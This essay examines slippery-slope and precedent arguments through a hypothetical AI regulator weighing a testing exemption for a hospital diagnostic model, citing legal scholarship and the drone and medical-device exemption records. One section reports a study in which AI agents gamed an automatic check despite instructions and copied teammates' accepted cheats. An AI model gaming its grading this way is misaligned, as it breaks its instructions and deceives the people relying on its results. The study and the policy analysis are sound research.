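The regulator has some discretion even where the table has "must exempt". It could treat the fact that the nurses' assistant can answer any question as a new reason against exemption, rather than just the absence of a reason for it. It could do the same with designing proteins. Horty's account shows which rankings contradict each other, but someone still has to decide which reasons to list, and earlier decisions don't bind a regulator very tightly if it can always add another reason.

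No ground for exempting the hospital group would oblige the regulator to reach A4, because a general model on sale to everyone can answer open-ended questions and no patient is waiting for it. The regulator can reach A4 only through decisions it was free to make differently. But each of those decisions can make the next exemption harder to refuse. If the regulator exempted the laboratory assistant because of *lives*, it would also have ranked *lives* above laboratory instructions, and would have lost its best reason for refusing the next drug company.

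### The justification the two cases share

Volokh reaches a similar conclusion without any ranking. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judicial-Judicial Equality Slippery Slopes and the Extension of Precedent*, he explains that when people say decision A would set a precedent for decision B, they usually mean that A would rest on some justification J that would also justify B. To test the colleague's claim about any link, we should ask for J and check what else it covers.

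"It saves lives" is a broad reason for an exemption. Makers of drug-search models, ambulance dispatch systems and crisis chatbots can all give it, and some of them will be right. It also describes what the product is for, but the testers want to know what the model can do. "It cannot answer open-ended questions" is much more relevant to the test, because a model that only returns a diagnosis is hard to use for planning an attack.

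That second ground looks safer, but it would also cover a protein-design model, which takes a specification and returns a sequence and can't answer open-ended questions either. That may be exactly the sort of model the testers most want to see. The official would do best to rely on both grounds together, and to add that the exempted model's outputs are limited to a list of known diseases.

The worst ground for an exemption would be "on balance, the benefits outweigh the risks". Volokh gives the example of a court that upholds a campus ban on racial slurs because its benefits outweigh its harms. The ban's supporters may promise that the ruling wouldn't justify banning reasoned arguments about race or religion, but the test is so vague that a later judge could easily decide that it does. An official in a hurry might well give a similar ground for exempting the hospital group, because it is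 true and nobody will object to it.

If the colleague is worried about A2, he could therefore ask for different wording instead of a refusal.

### Why lawyers still take slopes seriously

Narrow wording limits an exemption only if later decision-makers respect it. A judge who doesn't have to follow a precedent may extend it anyway, because she finds the line it drew arbitrary, hard to administer or unfair.

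Volokh's example is American free-speech law. In the 1930s and early 1940s, the Supreme Court ruled that the government could restrict political advocacy only if it created a "clear and present danger". In 1948 the Court extended protection to entertainment, largely because it found the line between entertainment and politics hard to draw. It later protected most sexual material too. No precedent required either step, so he calls this "precedential evolution rather than precedential command". In 1951 Justice Douglas still described obscenity as unworthy of protection, but he later reliably voted to protect sexual speech.

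*Analogical Persuasion* (Baker and Mezzetti, 2020) summarises two reasons Schauer gave for expecting this sort of trouble. The present court may not write clearly enough to limit its ruling, so that later courts or juries apply it to the danger case by mistake. Or later judges may not know where to draw the line and may feel uncomfortable drawing one. On either view, the judge refuses the harmless request because she doubts that she can convey her reasons to her successors. The official in the hospital case should have the same doubt if her file will go to people who never met the applicant.

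Eric Lode, whom LaFollette quotes in *Living on a Slippery Slope*, suggested a psychological reason, which is that people arguably tend to "assimilate closely related cases" even where logic would let them keep the cases apart. Judges often see closely related cases because lawyers look for them.

Stevens observes in her 2023 chapter that slope arguments are conspicuously common in legal decisions, and several writers have thought them valid or even strong there. That makes sense if courts have both a duty to treat like cases alike and the weaknesses that Schauer and Lode describe. The duty gives a later applicant a claim, and the weaknesses make the court more likely to accept a bad claim.

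Courts sometimes act on these arguments. In *Manning v. Caldwell* (2018), which Baker and Mezzetti cite, four homeless people challenged a Virginia law against possession of alcohol by "habitual drunkards", arguing that addiction compelled them to drink. A panel of federal judges rejected the claim, partly because child molesters and stalkers could also claim compulsion. The full court reversed the panel the following year. Judges on the same court, given the same precedents, disagreed about whether the slippery-slope argument justified rejecting the claim.

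### A chain that persuades a rational judge

Schauer's and Lode's accounts both depend on someone writing unclearly or reasoning badly. Baker and Mezzetti show mathematically that a slippery-slope argument can persuade even a judge who makes no mistakes.

They place each case on a line from 0 to 1 according to the probability that the judge, looking only at its merits, would want to refuse it. The hospital group's request is at 0 because she is sure she should grant it, and A4 is at 1 because she is sure she should not. An advocate who wants the hospital group refused picks one or more cases in between, and the judge has to decide all of them in order.

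The decision-maker tries to keep two kinds of loss low. The first comes from deciding a case wrongly and is larger for more important cases. The second comes from deciding two similar cases differently. It equals *k* when the cases are identical, shrinks as they get further apart, and reaches zero when they are at opposite ends of the line.

If the advocate mentions only the hospital group and A4, he loses, because the judge can treat such different cases differently without penalty. This expresses mathematically the earlier point that a slope needs intermediate cases. So he adds A2, which we suppose the judge puts at ½ because she thinks it could go either way. Suppose also that wrongly refusing the hospital group carries a penalty of 1, wrongly granting A4 carries a penalty of 10, and *k* is 3. The possible errors over A2 add the same amount to every option, so we can leave them out.

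| Hospital group | A2 | A4 | Cost to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| refuse | refuse | refuse | 1 |
| exempt | refuse | refuse | 1.5 |
| exempt | exempt | refuse | 1.5 |
| exempt | exempt | exempt | 10 |

She refuses all three, including the one she knows she should grant. If *k* were 1, drawing a line on either side of A2 would mean a loss of only 0.5, and she would exempt the hospital group.

The general conditions for a single intermediate case follow from the same comparison. Let *p* be its position, and let *h*, *m* and *d* be the costs of a wrong decision on the hospital group, the middle case and the danger case. The advocate wins if all three of these hold:

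- *d* ≥ *h* + (1 − 2*p*)*m*, so that refusing everyone is no worse than exempting everyone;
- *pk* ≥ *h* + (1 − 2*p*)*m*, so that it is no worse than drawing a line just before the danger case;
- (1 − *p*)*k* ≥ *h*, so that it is no worse than drawing a line just after the hospital group.

With a loss of 1 for each of the three errors and *k* at 5, *p* has to lie between ½ and ⅘. The advocate needs a case in the middle that the judge is unsure about or doesn't much care about. If the case is too much like the hospital group's, she can exempt both and easily refuse A4, and if it is too much like A4, she can refuse both and easily exempt the hospital group. In the hospital series the middle case is probably A2, which was also where the hospital group's own reasons stopped applying.

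Longer chains of cases work better for the advocate. In one version, the judge cares only about the two end cases and is penalised for inconsistency only between neighbours. The advocate should then space his cases evenly, so that no stopping point has a lower penalty than the others. With one intermediate case, he needs *k* to be at least twice *h*. With the colleague's three, the penalty for drawing a line anywhere is three-quarters of *k*, so *k* need only be about a third larger than *h*. With enough cases, any *k* above *h* is enough.

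This seems to contradict the earlier point that a longer chain gives the colleague more to defend. But Baker and Mezzetti's judge knows she will have to decide every case the advocate names, whereas a regulator doesn't know whether anyone will ever apply for A3. The colleague's cases are also unevenly spaced, with a wide gap between selling to research customers and selling to everyone. Baker and Mezzetti expect a judge to break a chain at such a gap.

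The judge in the table would never have granted A4. If she had exempted the hospital group and A2, she would have stopped there, with a loss of 1.5. She therefore refuses the hospital group to avoid having to draw a line, not because exempting it would have led her to A4. That may be reasonable if *k* measures real unfairness to the applicants she turns down. If *k* measures embarrassment or paperwork, the hospital group can fairly object that patients should not die to spare her that.

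The hospital group can also bring an analogy of its own. If the regulator let through a nearly identical scan reader last year, the group can argue that refusing this one would be inconsistent. Baker and Mezzetti find that this reply always stops the slope when every case matters equally. It can fail if A4 matters far more than the rest and the judge puts a high enough value on consistency. If she doesn't care about the middle cases at all, the group does better to offer no analogy, because each case it adds gives her another decision to be consistent with.

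### Whether a distinction is always available

Many critics think these worries underestimate our ability to tell cases apart. The legal scholar Rick Hills, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Misconception About Slippery Slope Arguments*, counters the slippery slope with the idea of a "conceptual ledge". He thinks there are "lots of natural resting places for the mind" if we look for a fine-grained enough theory. The hospital series has several, including the differences between a diagnosis and a conversation and between a patient on a ward now and a patient ten years from now.

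Humanist Perspectives' *The Famous, or Infamous, Slippery Slope* goes further and calls the argument a misuse of precedent. Reasoning from relevantly similar cases is respectable in law, administration and ethics, but a slope argument depends on the assumption that legitimate cases are relevantly similar to the ones we fear. The colleague is open to this objection because he concedes that A0 is harmless but insists that A4 is intolerable, so he must already believe that they differ in a way that matters.

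Volokh agrees with Hills that very few distinctions are logically impossible, but replies, as he usually does, that people may not draw them. He points out that the Supreme Court went from protecting contraception for married couples to protecting it for unmarried ones, then abortion and sexual autonomy, despite assurances from some supporters of the first step. He admits, though, that we often can't tell whether an earlier decision made a later one more likely or whether the later one would have happened anyway. He also concluded that same-sex marriage probably wouldn't lead to polygamous marriage, even though some of the arguments for one also support the other.

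The colleague therefore still needs evidence of how officials behave, which precedent can't supply. In *What's Wrong with Slippery Slope Arguments?*, Govier (1982) came to a similar view. She divided slope arguments into conceptual, precedential, causal and mixed ones, and argued that only the mixed ones are ever likely to be sound.

The appeal to human weakness can also be used against slippery-slope arguments themselves. *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments* holds that all such arguments depend on our being imperfect at making distinctions and sticking to them. But then we will also be imperfect at telling good slope arguments from bad ones, which gives us a slope argument against using any of them. A regulator that turns down the hospital group for fear of A4 may face the same objection to every later request, however safe.

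### Who has to be consistent

How much all this matters depends on how much the people deciding lose by being inconsistent, which is Baker and Mezzetti's *k*. This loss varies a great deal between institutions.

Precedent binds courts most strongly. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, lower courts must follow higher ones, and most appeal courts must normally follow their own earlier decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that they must do so even if the earlier decision was wrong, unless they have the power to overrule it. If a court ordered the regulator to exempt the hospital group, a second group could rely on that ruling in any court below that one. The colleague therefore has far more reason to worry about losing a lawsuit than about granting an exemption voluntarily.

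Barber (2023) writes in *Why Precedent Works* that even a judge who evaded precedent would face few formal penalties beyond criticism by a higher court. The judge could shade the facts, deliberately misread old cases or leave them out. Barber thinks precedent works because judges' professional peers expect them to follow it and assess how well they do. A new AI regulator, staffed by engineers, lawyers and former company employees, may not yet have such shared expectations.

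Agencies mostly have to explain their decisions. An American court can set aside an agency's decision as arbitrary if the agency treats similar applicants differently without giving a reason. But the agency can still change its policy. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court said that an agency must acknowledge the change and have good reasons for it, but need not prove that the new policy is better than the old. The link from A0 to A1 is therefore strong for the invented regulator, which would struggle to explain refusing an identical scan reader. At A2, the regulator could explain a refusal in a paragraph. A second applicant also can't cite an exemption that the agency never published.

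Legislatures hardly need to be consistent. They can exempt hospitals but not drug companies because hospitals are popular, and the next legislature can reverse both choices. Judges have to give principled reasons for the lines they draw, so Volokh expects them to be more reluctant than legislators or voters to accept a compromise they think is illogical. Statutes are full of such compromises, and the revenue threshold that Anthropic proposes would be another. A company just above the threshold could not escape the rules by citing the exemption of a company just below it. An exemption for medical models might still spread, but lobbying would be a more likely cause than precedent.

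Companies deciding on their own safety policies are closer to private individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people don't normally feel bound by their own past decisions unless somebody has relied on them or come to expect the same again. A company that skips a test for one model can run it on the next without owing anyone an explanation, unless a law or contract says otherwise. Baker and Mezzetti find that no analogy will persuade when *k* is zero. The precedent argument is therefore at its weakest inside a company, except where staff or customers have come to count on equal treatment. Managers are equally free to reverse a refusal, so a product team that was denied an exemption in March can ask again in June and may get it.

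## Other pressures that turn one exemption into many

A company with no duty to be consistent, or a regulator that could lawfully refuse the second applicant, can still grant one exemption after another. Volokh catalogued the ways this can happen. He first imagines a world in which voters and officials are fully rational and have unlimited time, and in which anyone who can't have her favourite policy wants the one nearest to it. In that world, one exemption would rarely lead to others, because a majority that opposed A4 before the hospital group applied would still oppose it afterwards. Many of his mechanisms depend on real people departing from these assumptions.

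He wrote about voters, legislators and judges, and says only in a footnote that much of his analysis may also fit administrative decisions. Applying it to the hospital group's regulator therefore takes some guesswork.

### The next step gets cheaper

In an example of Volokh's, a city considers putting police cameras on its street lamps. Of its voters, 20% want no cameras, 20% want cameras whose tapes the police soon wipe, and 60% want cameras with face recognition and a permanent archive. But 30% of the people who want either kind of camera think they cost too much. The full system therefore gets 42% of the vote and fails, while the modest one gets 56% and passes. Once the city has paid for the cameras, the objection about cost disappears, and 60% vote to add face recognition. The people who wanted only modest cameras have helped bring in a system they oppose, though nobody has changed their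 mind about surveillance.

To exempt the hospital group, the regulator might have to design an application form, hire two assessors and set up a way for doctors to report faults. A second hospital group could use all of these. The regulator's lawyers would already have settled whether the statute allows exemptions. Officials would also have gained experience, which Volokh includes among the ways a first step makes the next one easier, since some people oppose a policy only because they expect the government to bungle it.

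All this would make the step from A0 to A1 easier, and perhaps the one to A2. It would do little for A4, because a reporting line for radiologists wouldn't reveal that a stranger was using a general model to plan a cyber attack. The city could avoid its slippery slope by buying cameras that don't work with face recognition software. Similarly, the regulator could hire assessors who know only medical imaging, so that it would have to start again for a research model.

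### Equal treatment where no law requires it

Some people would rather exempt everyone than exempt a favoured few, even if they dislike exemptions altogether. Volokh uses voting models to show how a minority of such people can bring about a result that would have failed if proposed at the start. Suppose the regulator's nine-member board needs six votes to change its policy.

| Members | Like best | Like second best | Like least |
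|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No exemptions | Exempt medical and research models | Exempt medical models only |
| 2 | Exempt medical models only | No exemptions | Exempt medical and research models |
| 4 | Exempt medical and research models | Exempt medical models only | No exemptions |

A motion to exempt medical and research models together gets four of the six votes it needs. A motion to exempt only medical models gets six and passes. A motion to add research models then gets seven, because the three strictest members think it unfair to test a drug company's model and not a hospital's. A motion to return to testing all models gets five votes and fails. The two moderates whose votes were needed to pass the medical exemption end up with the policy they like least.

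This could make the step from A1 to A2 more likely, which looked doubtful because neither of the hospital group's reasons applies to research models. The strict members need only dislike unequal treatment to support it, but the result depends on how many of them do. If two of the three preferred a narrow exemption to a broad one, the motion to add research models would get five votes and fail. Volokh advises moderates to ask how many current opponents of the wider policy would switch sides once the narrow one was in place, and on a board of nine the official could ask her colleagues directly.

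A halfway position can also collapse because it is awkward to administer. At A3 the regulator has to decide who counts as a research customer, including in hard cases such as start-ups with two biologists and universities that sell their partners access. Volokh describes how the US Supreme Court came to protect unusual religious beliefs as well as the central practices of established faiths, partly because the justices thought secular courts shouldn't judge which beliefs were central. Officials may be just as uncomfortable telling a scientist that her work isn't research, and they could avoid having to do so by letting developers sell to anyone, which is A4.

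The colleague gave no cause for that last step, and this could be one. But a regulator tired of checking customers could also go back to testing every general model. A published list of accredited laboratories would remove most of the nuisance of checking customers.

One of Volokh's mechanisms would probably push the regulator back toward stricter rules. Some people who think a law slightly unwise still hate to see others flout it, so once the law exists, they vote for stricter enforcement. If research customers at A3 began passing untested models to their friends, such people might demand a return to testing.

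### People come to think differently

Most people have no time to study drugs policy, so they may reasonably take a drug's illegality as evidence that it is dangerous. Volokh argues that laws change opinions in this way, and he cites a survey by Sniderman and Piazza in which support for racial preferences in federal contracting rose from 43% to 57% when interviewers told people that Congress had enacted them. He expects the effect to be strongest on complicated subjects, among people without firm views who trust the institution that made the decision. Testing AI models for attack capabilities is complicated, and few people have firm views on computing thresholds. A legislator who hears that the regulator exempted one medical model from testing may conclude that medical models are safe, though this is less likely if she thinks the regulator was doing a favour for a well-connected hospital.

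People may also forget why the regulator granted the exemption. In 1979 the Supreme Court let the police record the numbers a person dialled without a warrant. One of its three reasons was that customers knew phone companies kept such records for billing and other business purposes. When Americans argued in 2001 over tracking people's internet use, both sides relied on the 1979 decision but no longer discussed that reason, which didn't fit the internet. Volokh thinks people are more likely to forget a reason when a decision rests on several together.

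That is awkward for the official, whose narrowest option was to cite *lives* and *closed* together. A lawyer would notice both, but a busy minister might remember only that the regulator exempts models that save lives. The official should probably still cite both, because together they give her successors a good reason to refuse the nurses' chat assistant.

The number of exemptions matters too. Volokh thinks people can still regard a rule as a rule when it has one or two exceptions, but each further exception makes them more likely to decide that there isn't really a rule. Exceptions do less damage if they fit an obvious category, such as emergencies. The hospital group can point out that it is asking for the first exemption and that its patients are dying now.

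A proposal can also start to look moderate when more extreme ones appear beside it. Volokh reports an experiment by Simonson and Tversky (1992) in which people judged which camera was the better deal. Half of those offered a cheap model and a mid-priced one chose the mid-priced one. In another group, which was also offered an expensive model, people preferred the mid-priced camera to the cheap one by more than two and a half to one. Kelman, Rottenstreich and Tversky later found the same effect in legal decisions by mock juries. If the regulator had already reached A1, exempting research models might look like a compromise between exempting medical models and exempting general ones. This effect would help A4 less, since the only more extreme option is repealing the rule.

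Finally, people can draw the wrong lesson from experience. If the diagnostic model is released untested and two years pass without an attack, somebody may say the test was never needed. But a model that can only return a diagnosis was unlikely to help an attacker, so those two years provide very little evidence about research models. The benefits will also be easier to see than the risks, because the hospital can name patients it has treated sooner. Volokh suggests that people who fear the later step should insist on a sound method of evaluation while they are negotiating the first step. The regulator could state in its decision that two years without an attack will not count as evidence about any other kind of model.

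### Nobody fights over a small step

Some exemptions go through because hardly anyone bothers to oppose them. Voters would rather spend their limited time on big changes, and legislators often defer to colleagues on small ones. Volokh adds that journalists who covered the first step in a series are less likely to cover the sixth or seventh. An official with two hundred files to review may look hard at the strange ones and approve anything that resembles last month's, even if she doesn't want wider exemptions, because objecting is more trouble than she thinks it is worth.

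People also dislike looking like fanatics. The colleague is fighting over one model he admits is probably harmless, and he may not want to do that every month. Developers who keep asking for exemptions have less reason to be embarrassed.

This mechanism could lead the regulator to exempt one scan reader after another, and then models that suggest doses. It couldn't take the regulator from A3 to A4 in a single step, because people would notice if general models went on sale to everyone untested, but they might not notice if the regulator widened its definition of a research customer a little each year.

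To stop this, somebody has to keep count of the steps. Volokh thinks pressure groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union do some of this counting, and that this helps explain why they so often seem unreasonable about small things. He also admits that a series of small steps can meet more resistance than one large one. If some voters oppose every tax rise, a government may find it easier to raise a tax from 20% to 40% at once than to fight over two points ten times. Developers facing a determined campaign for testing might likewise find many small exemptions harder to win than one large one.

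### Power and the appearance of power

An exemption can create a group that wants more exemptions. Volokh imagines a legislature that legalises marijuana but bans advertising for it. The new industry would have money, employees and customers, and it could use them to get the advertising ban lifted.

The balance of power can shift even if no one changes their mind. Suppose half the population own guns and oppose a handgun ban by 80% to 20%, while the other half favour it by 75% to 25%. Overall, 52.5% oppose the ban. The legislature then requires expensive safety training, which puts off new buyers until only 40% of people own guns. Now 53% of the public favour the ban, although opinion within each group is the same as before.

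In the hospital case, developers with exemptions would earn money from untested models and could spend some of it on lobbying. Testing firms would lose customers and be less able to lobby for the rule. Exempting one hospital group would make little difference to either side. But by A3, the exempted developers would include makers of general models, who would gain most from selling to everyone. Lobbying therefore explains the last link, from A3 to A4, much better than precedent does, since a lobbyist doesn't need to show that A4 resembles A3.

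But not every developer wants weaker rules. Anthropic and OpenAI have both called for compulsory independent assessment. An exempted company also has an advantage while its rivals must wait for a test, so the hospital group might quietly oppose A1.

A movement's apparent power matters as well. In 1991 the US House of Representatives passed the Brady Bill, a gun control measure that the National Rifle Association had fought. Charles Schumer, then a congressman, announced that the association's "stranglehold" on Congress was broken. According to Volokh, political momentum arises because legislators don't know how many votes they will lose by opposing a movement and guess from how it did last time.

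Developers could make similar guesses about the regulator. Some who had thought the regulator would never grant an exemption would apply after hearing about the hospital group, including some that aren't hospitals. Volokh's remedy is a bargain in which each side wins something, so that neither looks like the victor. For example, the regulator could exempt the hospital group on the same day that it extended testing to some models below the threshold. Volokh also thinks gun registration might energise gun-rights groups, and losing over A0 might likewise make supporters of AI testing fight harder over A1.

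### Slopes as chains of arguments

An official normally has to give a reason for each exemption, however hard developers lobby. In *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, the economists Rizzo and Whitman centre their theory on such reasons. They describe a slope as a chain of arguments in which accepting a good argument for one decision makes people more likely to accept a bad argument for a later one. In their theory, changes in the world matter only when somebody bases an argument on them.

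One of their examples is a cap on the price of milk. Farmers earn less, so they produce less, and consumers who can't get milk then call for caps on the prices of cows and other inputs. An exemption for medical models could work the same way. Developers would have a reason to describe their models as medical, applications would pile up, and officials would start arguing that nobody could realistically test them all.

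Rizzo and Whitman call this a macroprocess because it needs many people, whereas a microprocess can happen within one person's reasoning. Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, might start by accepting that rest is good and end by accepting that laziness is good, if he justified each choice by its similarity to the previous one. An official could reason her way from A0 to A2 in the same way without pressure from any applicant. A second reader might catch her mistake but wouldn't reduce the number of applicants.

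They also set out three objections to slope arguments in general:

- The automaton objection asks why later officials couldn't simply refuse the bad exemption.
- The imputation objection says that if A0 foreseeably leads to A4, the harm of A4 already counts against A0, so A0 shouldn't tempt anyone.
- The presentism objection asks why today's opinion of A4 should override the opinion of the people who will actually decide on it.

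Volokh's voting models answer the automaton objection, since the strict members of the board choose to exempt research models when they could refuse. The imputation objection assumes that people can foresee the whole chain of decisions, but the two moderates on the board of nine may not have known how their strict colleagues would vote.

Presentism is harder to answer. If the regulator had watched laboratories use untested models safely for ten years, it might know something about A4 that the colleague doesn't. Volokh admits that some people call learning what others call desensitisation. He would accept the risk of changing other people's minds only if he doubted his own opposition to the later step and expected whatever persuaded them to persuade him too. The colleague should therefore object to A0 on this ground only if he expects people to change their minds for bad reasons, such as two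 years without incident with a model that was never likely to help an attacker.

Rizzo and Whitman also distinguish the slippery-slope argument from the slide it predicts. People who believe the argument may prevent the slide. If a regulator grants one exemption and then stops, the colleague who warned of a slide may have been wrong, or the regulator may have stopped because of his warning.

### Imitation among AI agents

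In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested how rule-breaking spreads between AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little human direction. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how work is graded to get a pass mark. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents from six frontier models. Each agent got a programming problem with an automatic check that no correct answer could pass. Vaid instructed the agents not to cheat, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish.

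When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat that the check had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Rejecting a cheat only partly stopped other agents from copying it, which suggests they were not following precedent alone. In one experiment, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid offers two compatible explanations: acceptance works as permission, and the record shows agents a method that passes. The second is closer to imitation than to precedent.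 Similarly, a developer could learn from a refused application how to word a better one.

Other results are less helpful to the colleague's argument. Of the agents shown an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% cheated on the next one in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% versus 32%. If officials behaved similarly, a bad habit would mostly leave with the official who formed it. Results also varied greatly by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty check in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

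Timing also mattered. After an honest teammate posted a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabelled in the record, compared with 82% when it was marked as accepted. On that evidence, the colleague is right to speak up before A0 rather than wait for A1.

Vaid's agents resemble developers more than regulators. They broke a rule that was still in force, without an exemption, and the automatic check didn't become more lenient as the cheats accumulated. The experiments support the idea that one success encourages more attempts, but they are weak evidence about whether officials would keep granting exemptions. About four-fifths of the agents also ran on a single model, so having many of them adds little evidence about how a board of different people would behave.

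According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, it is unclear how much agents influenced one another in a real incident where misbehaviour seems to have spread through a message board. The agents probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid mostly avoided this problem by planting the first cheat. A regulator can't do that, and the developers who cite the hospital group's exemption might have applied without it.

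The studies of people have their own limits. Simonson and Tversky's subjects were comparing cameras, and Sniderman and Piazza's were answering a survey, whereas a board may take months over a decision, hear from lawyers and have to defend itself to a minister or a judge. That process might slow a slide from one exemption to many, because somebody would check each comparison between cases. It might also speed one up, if members who had defended the first exemption in public didn't want to admit a mistake.

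None of these experiments followed the same decision-makers through a sequence like the colleague's four links. The pressures differ from link to link, so even a large effect at one link is weak evidence about the next. For example, a board might exempt research models out of fairness to drug companies but still resist lobbying over A4.

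## Exemptions from other technology rules: which spread and which did not

Officials have granted one exemption after another from rules on drones, medical devices, spacecraft and motor fuel, which have longer records than rules on AI. The colleague could cite these records to support his prediction, but a long list of exemptions doesn't show that the first one led to the rest. If twenty hospitals asked to skip the test in the same month because the testers' queue had reached a year, the regulator might exempt all twenty, and it might have exempted the other nineteen even if the first had never applied.

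### Telling a precedent from a common cause

Van der Burg complained that Walton ignored the problem of telling whether an early step causes a later one or both are symptoms of some wider change. In his example, the growing acceptance that doctors need a patient's informed consent may be one sign of a growing respect for autonomy, which might someday also lead people to accept infanticide. Even then, informed consent wouldn't have caused people to accept infanticide, and opposing informed consent wouldn't have prevented it. Van der Burg found it harder to say whether accepting abortion would be a symptom or a cause, and he thought we would need a theory of social causation to tell.

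Dates are sometimes enough to rebut a claim that one exemption led to another. One of van der Burg's critics quoted a newspaper report from August 1992 that Dutch paediatricians were seeking permission for mercy killings of severely handicapped newborns, four months after parliament had effectively decriminalised euthanasia for adults. Van der Burg replied that the paediatricians had been struggling with the question for at least ten years. Parliament also hadn't yet made the decision that had supposedly encouraged them, since its lower house approved the change only in February 1993.

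Four questions help in reading any record of exemptions:

- Did officials rely on the first exemption when they granted the later ones?
- Was there an older pressure that would have produced the later exemptions anyway?
- How many requests did officials refuse?
- Was the result harmful?

Citations are the easiest evidence to find, but they don't prove that one exemption led to another. An official who would have exempted the second hospital anyway will still cite the first to avoid writing out the reasons again. The first exemption can also influence later applicants who copy it without saying so.

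Refusals matter because officials who granted all fifty requests they received seem to have stopped saying no, while officials who granted fifty out of a thousand seem to have still been choosing. Harm matters because the colleague's argument depends on exemptions leading to an intolerable result. A regulator that exempts hundreds of harmless models may only have found that its rule was too broad.

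### Drones

American aviation law normally requires an aircraft to have an airworthiness certificate, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had designed its certification process for aircraft with people on board. In a 2012 Act, Congress ordered a general rule for small drones. Section 333 of the Act let the government excuse low-risk flights from certification in the meantime.

The FAA granted the first six drone exemptions on 25 September 2014, all for film and television work. Gettinger and Holland Michel (2016), in *Analysis of U.S. Drone Exemptions 2014-2015*, counted 30 exemptions in March 2015, 178 in April and 249 in May. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA Lacks a Risk-Based Oversight Process for Civil Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016) gives 34 for March and 314 for May, but both sources show a sudden jump. By the end of 2015 there were 2,732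 exemptions. The FAA's complete list, *Section 333 Authorizations Granted*, has 5,541 entries.

Precedent helped to cause that jump. The FAA's first reviews took as long as 215 days. In 2015 it began using contractors and a template to speed up requests that were substantially similar to ones it had already granted. Under this system, the FAA's *Exemption No. 11524* (2015) let Pro Drones Canada use a small drone for work such as inspecting pipelines. The FAA cited four earlier exemptions, found the new request similar to them "in all material respects" and adopted the same reasons. It also said that it need not publish a summary of the request because the exemption "would not set a precedent". Presumably it meant that the four earlier exemptions had already set the precedent.

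Applicants understood that earlier approvals could help their own petitions. Pro Drones asked the FAA for faster treatment because its plans resembled ones the agency had approved, and it warned that its customers might soon file very similar petitions. Gettinger and Holland Michel found that petitions listing many uses often seemed to copy an earlier petition with minimal changes.

But Congress had already ordered the general rule more than two years before the first exemption, and the FAA published a draft in February 2015, before the monthly numbers jumped. Most of these operators could therefore probably have flown once the final rule took effect in August 2016, even without exemptions. The exemptions let them start earlier. They may also have affected what the rule allowed, since the FAA's *Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016) lists experience with exemptions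 among the things it drew on.

The FAA's drone exemptions spread to many more people and purposes, but not to much more dangerous flights. Film companies received them first, followed by estate agents, builders, farmers and emergency services. The average exemption covered 1.42 kinds of work in the first eight months and 2.38 in the last three months of 2015. The FAA also relaxed some conditions, for instance by raising the height limit in its standard flight authorisation from 200 to 400 feet. But a typical operator still had to fly by day, within sight, with a drone weighing less than 55 pounds. If the hospital regulator had behaved this way, it would have exempted thousands of medical models and no general ones.

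It is hard to say how often the FAA refused exemptions. Gettinger and Holland Michel built their database from letters granting them, so it can't give a refusal rate. The FAA did turn down three drone models that one operator wanted to add in July 2015, though a later FAA letter reopened the question. In *A New Regime*, Bell (2016) reported that more than 7,000 petitions were still pending in June 2016.

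The harm came mainly from poor supervision. The Inspector General's auditors found that the FAA didn't check whether operators met or understood the conditions of their exemptions. Some flew without the required pilot's licence or didn't know they were forbidden to fly at night. One FAA office had reports that an operator was regularly flying at night, but it didn't pass them to field staff until an inspector asked four months later. The FAA often didn't know where operators were, because many had applied through lawyers and it had recorded only the lawyer's address. One operator flew in 12 places across six states in a month.

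This fits Walton's feasibility argument better than his dangerous precedent argument. Each exemption may have been reasonable, but the FAA couldn't supervise 5,500 of them. Reports of drones, mostly from pilots, rose from 238 in 2014 to more than 1,100 in 2015. Those reports are weak evidence about the exemptions, because more than 500,000 owners had registered drones by the time of the audit and at most about one in a hundred held an exemption.

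The general rule ended most of the exemptions by making them unnecessary. It was more permissive than the exemptions, but it required new drone pilots to pass a knowledge test. The FAA estimated that the rule would bring net benefits of $733 million to $9 billion over five years. The colleague can cite the drone case as evidence that exemptions multiply, but it is poor evidence that they end in disaster.

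### Medical devices

Most new medical devices in the United States reach the market through the 510(k) route. The manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. A device cleared this way can then serve as the predicate for a later one. The oldest predicates date from before 1976. RAPS (2023), a professional body for regulatory specialists, reports that more than 3,000 devices a year use the route.

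A 510(k) clearance isn't strictly an exemption, because the FDA is applying its rules, but it resembles an exemption based on precedent. In *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023) explain critics' worry that a device can "piggyback" on the assumed safety of its predicates without independent testing. The FDA also compares each new device with a recent one rather than the first in the chain, and the hospital series would have to work the same way to get much beyond A2.

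The result can be "predicate creep", in which many small differences add up to a large one. Lefkovich and Rothenberg traced the ancestors of the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot cleared in 2009. They found 50 devices in 15 of the FDA's product categories, including categories for surgical sponges and operating tables. A sponge is not substantially equivalent to a robot, but the chain linked them, partly because manufacturers could combine features from several predicates.

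That kind of combination can be dangerous. The DePuy ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant, combined three features, each from a different predicate. The FDA accepted all three predicates as safe, and the manufacturer didn't have to test the combination on patients. The implant later shed metal particles, and the manufacturer had to recall it.

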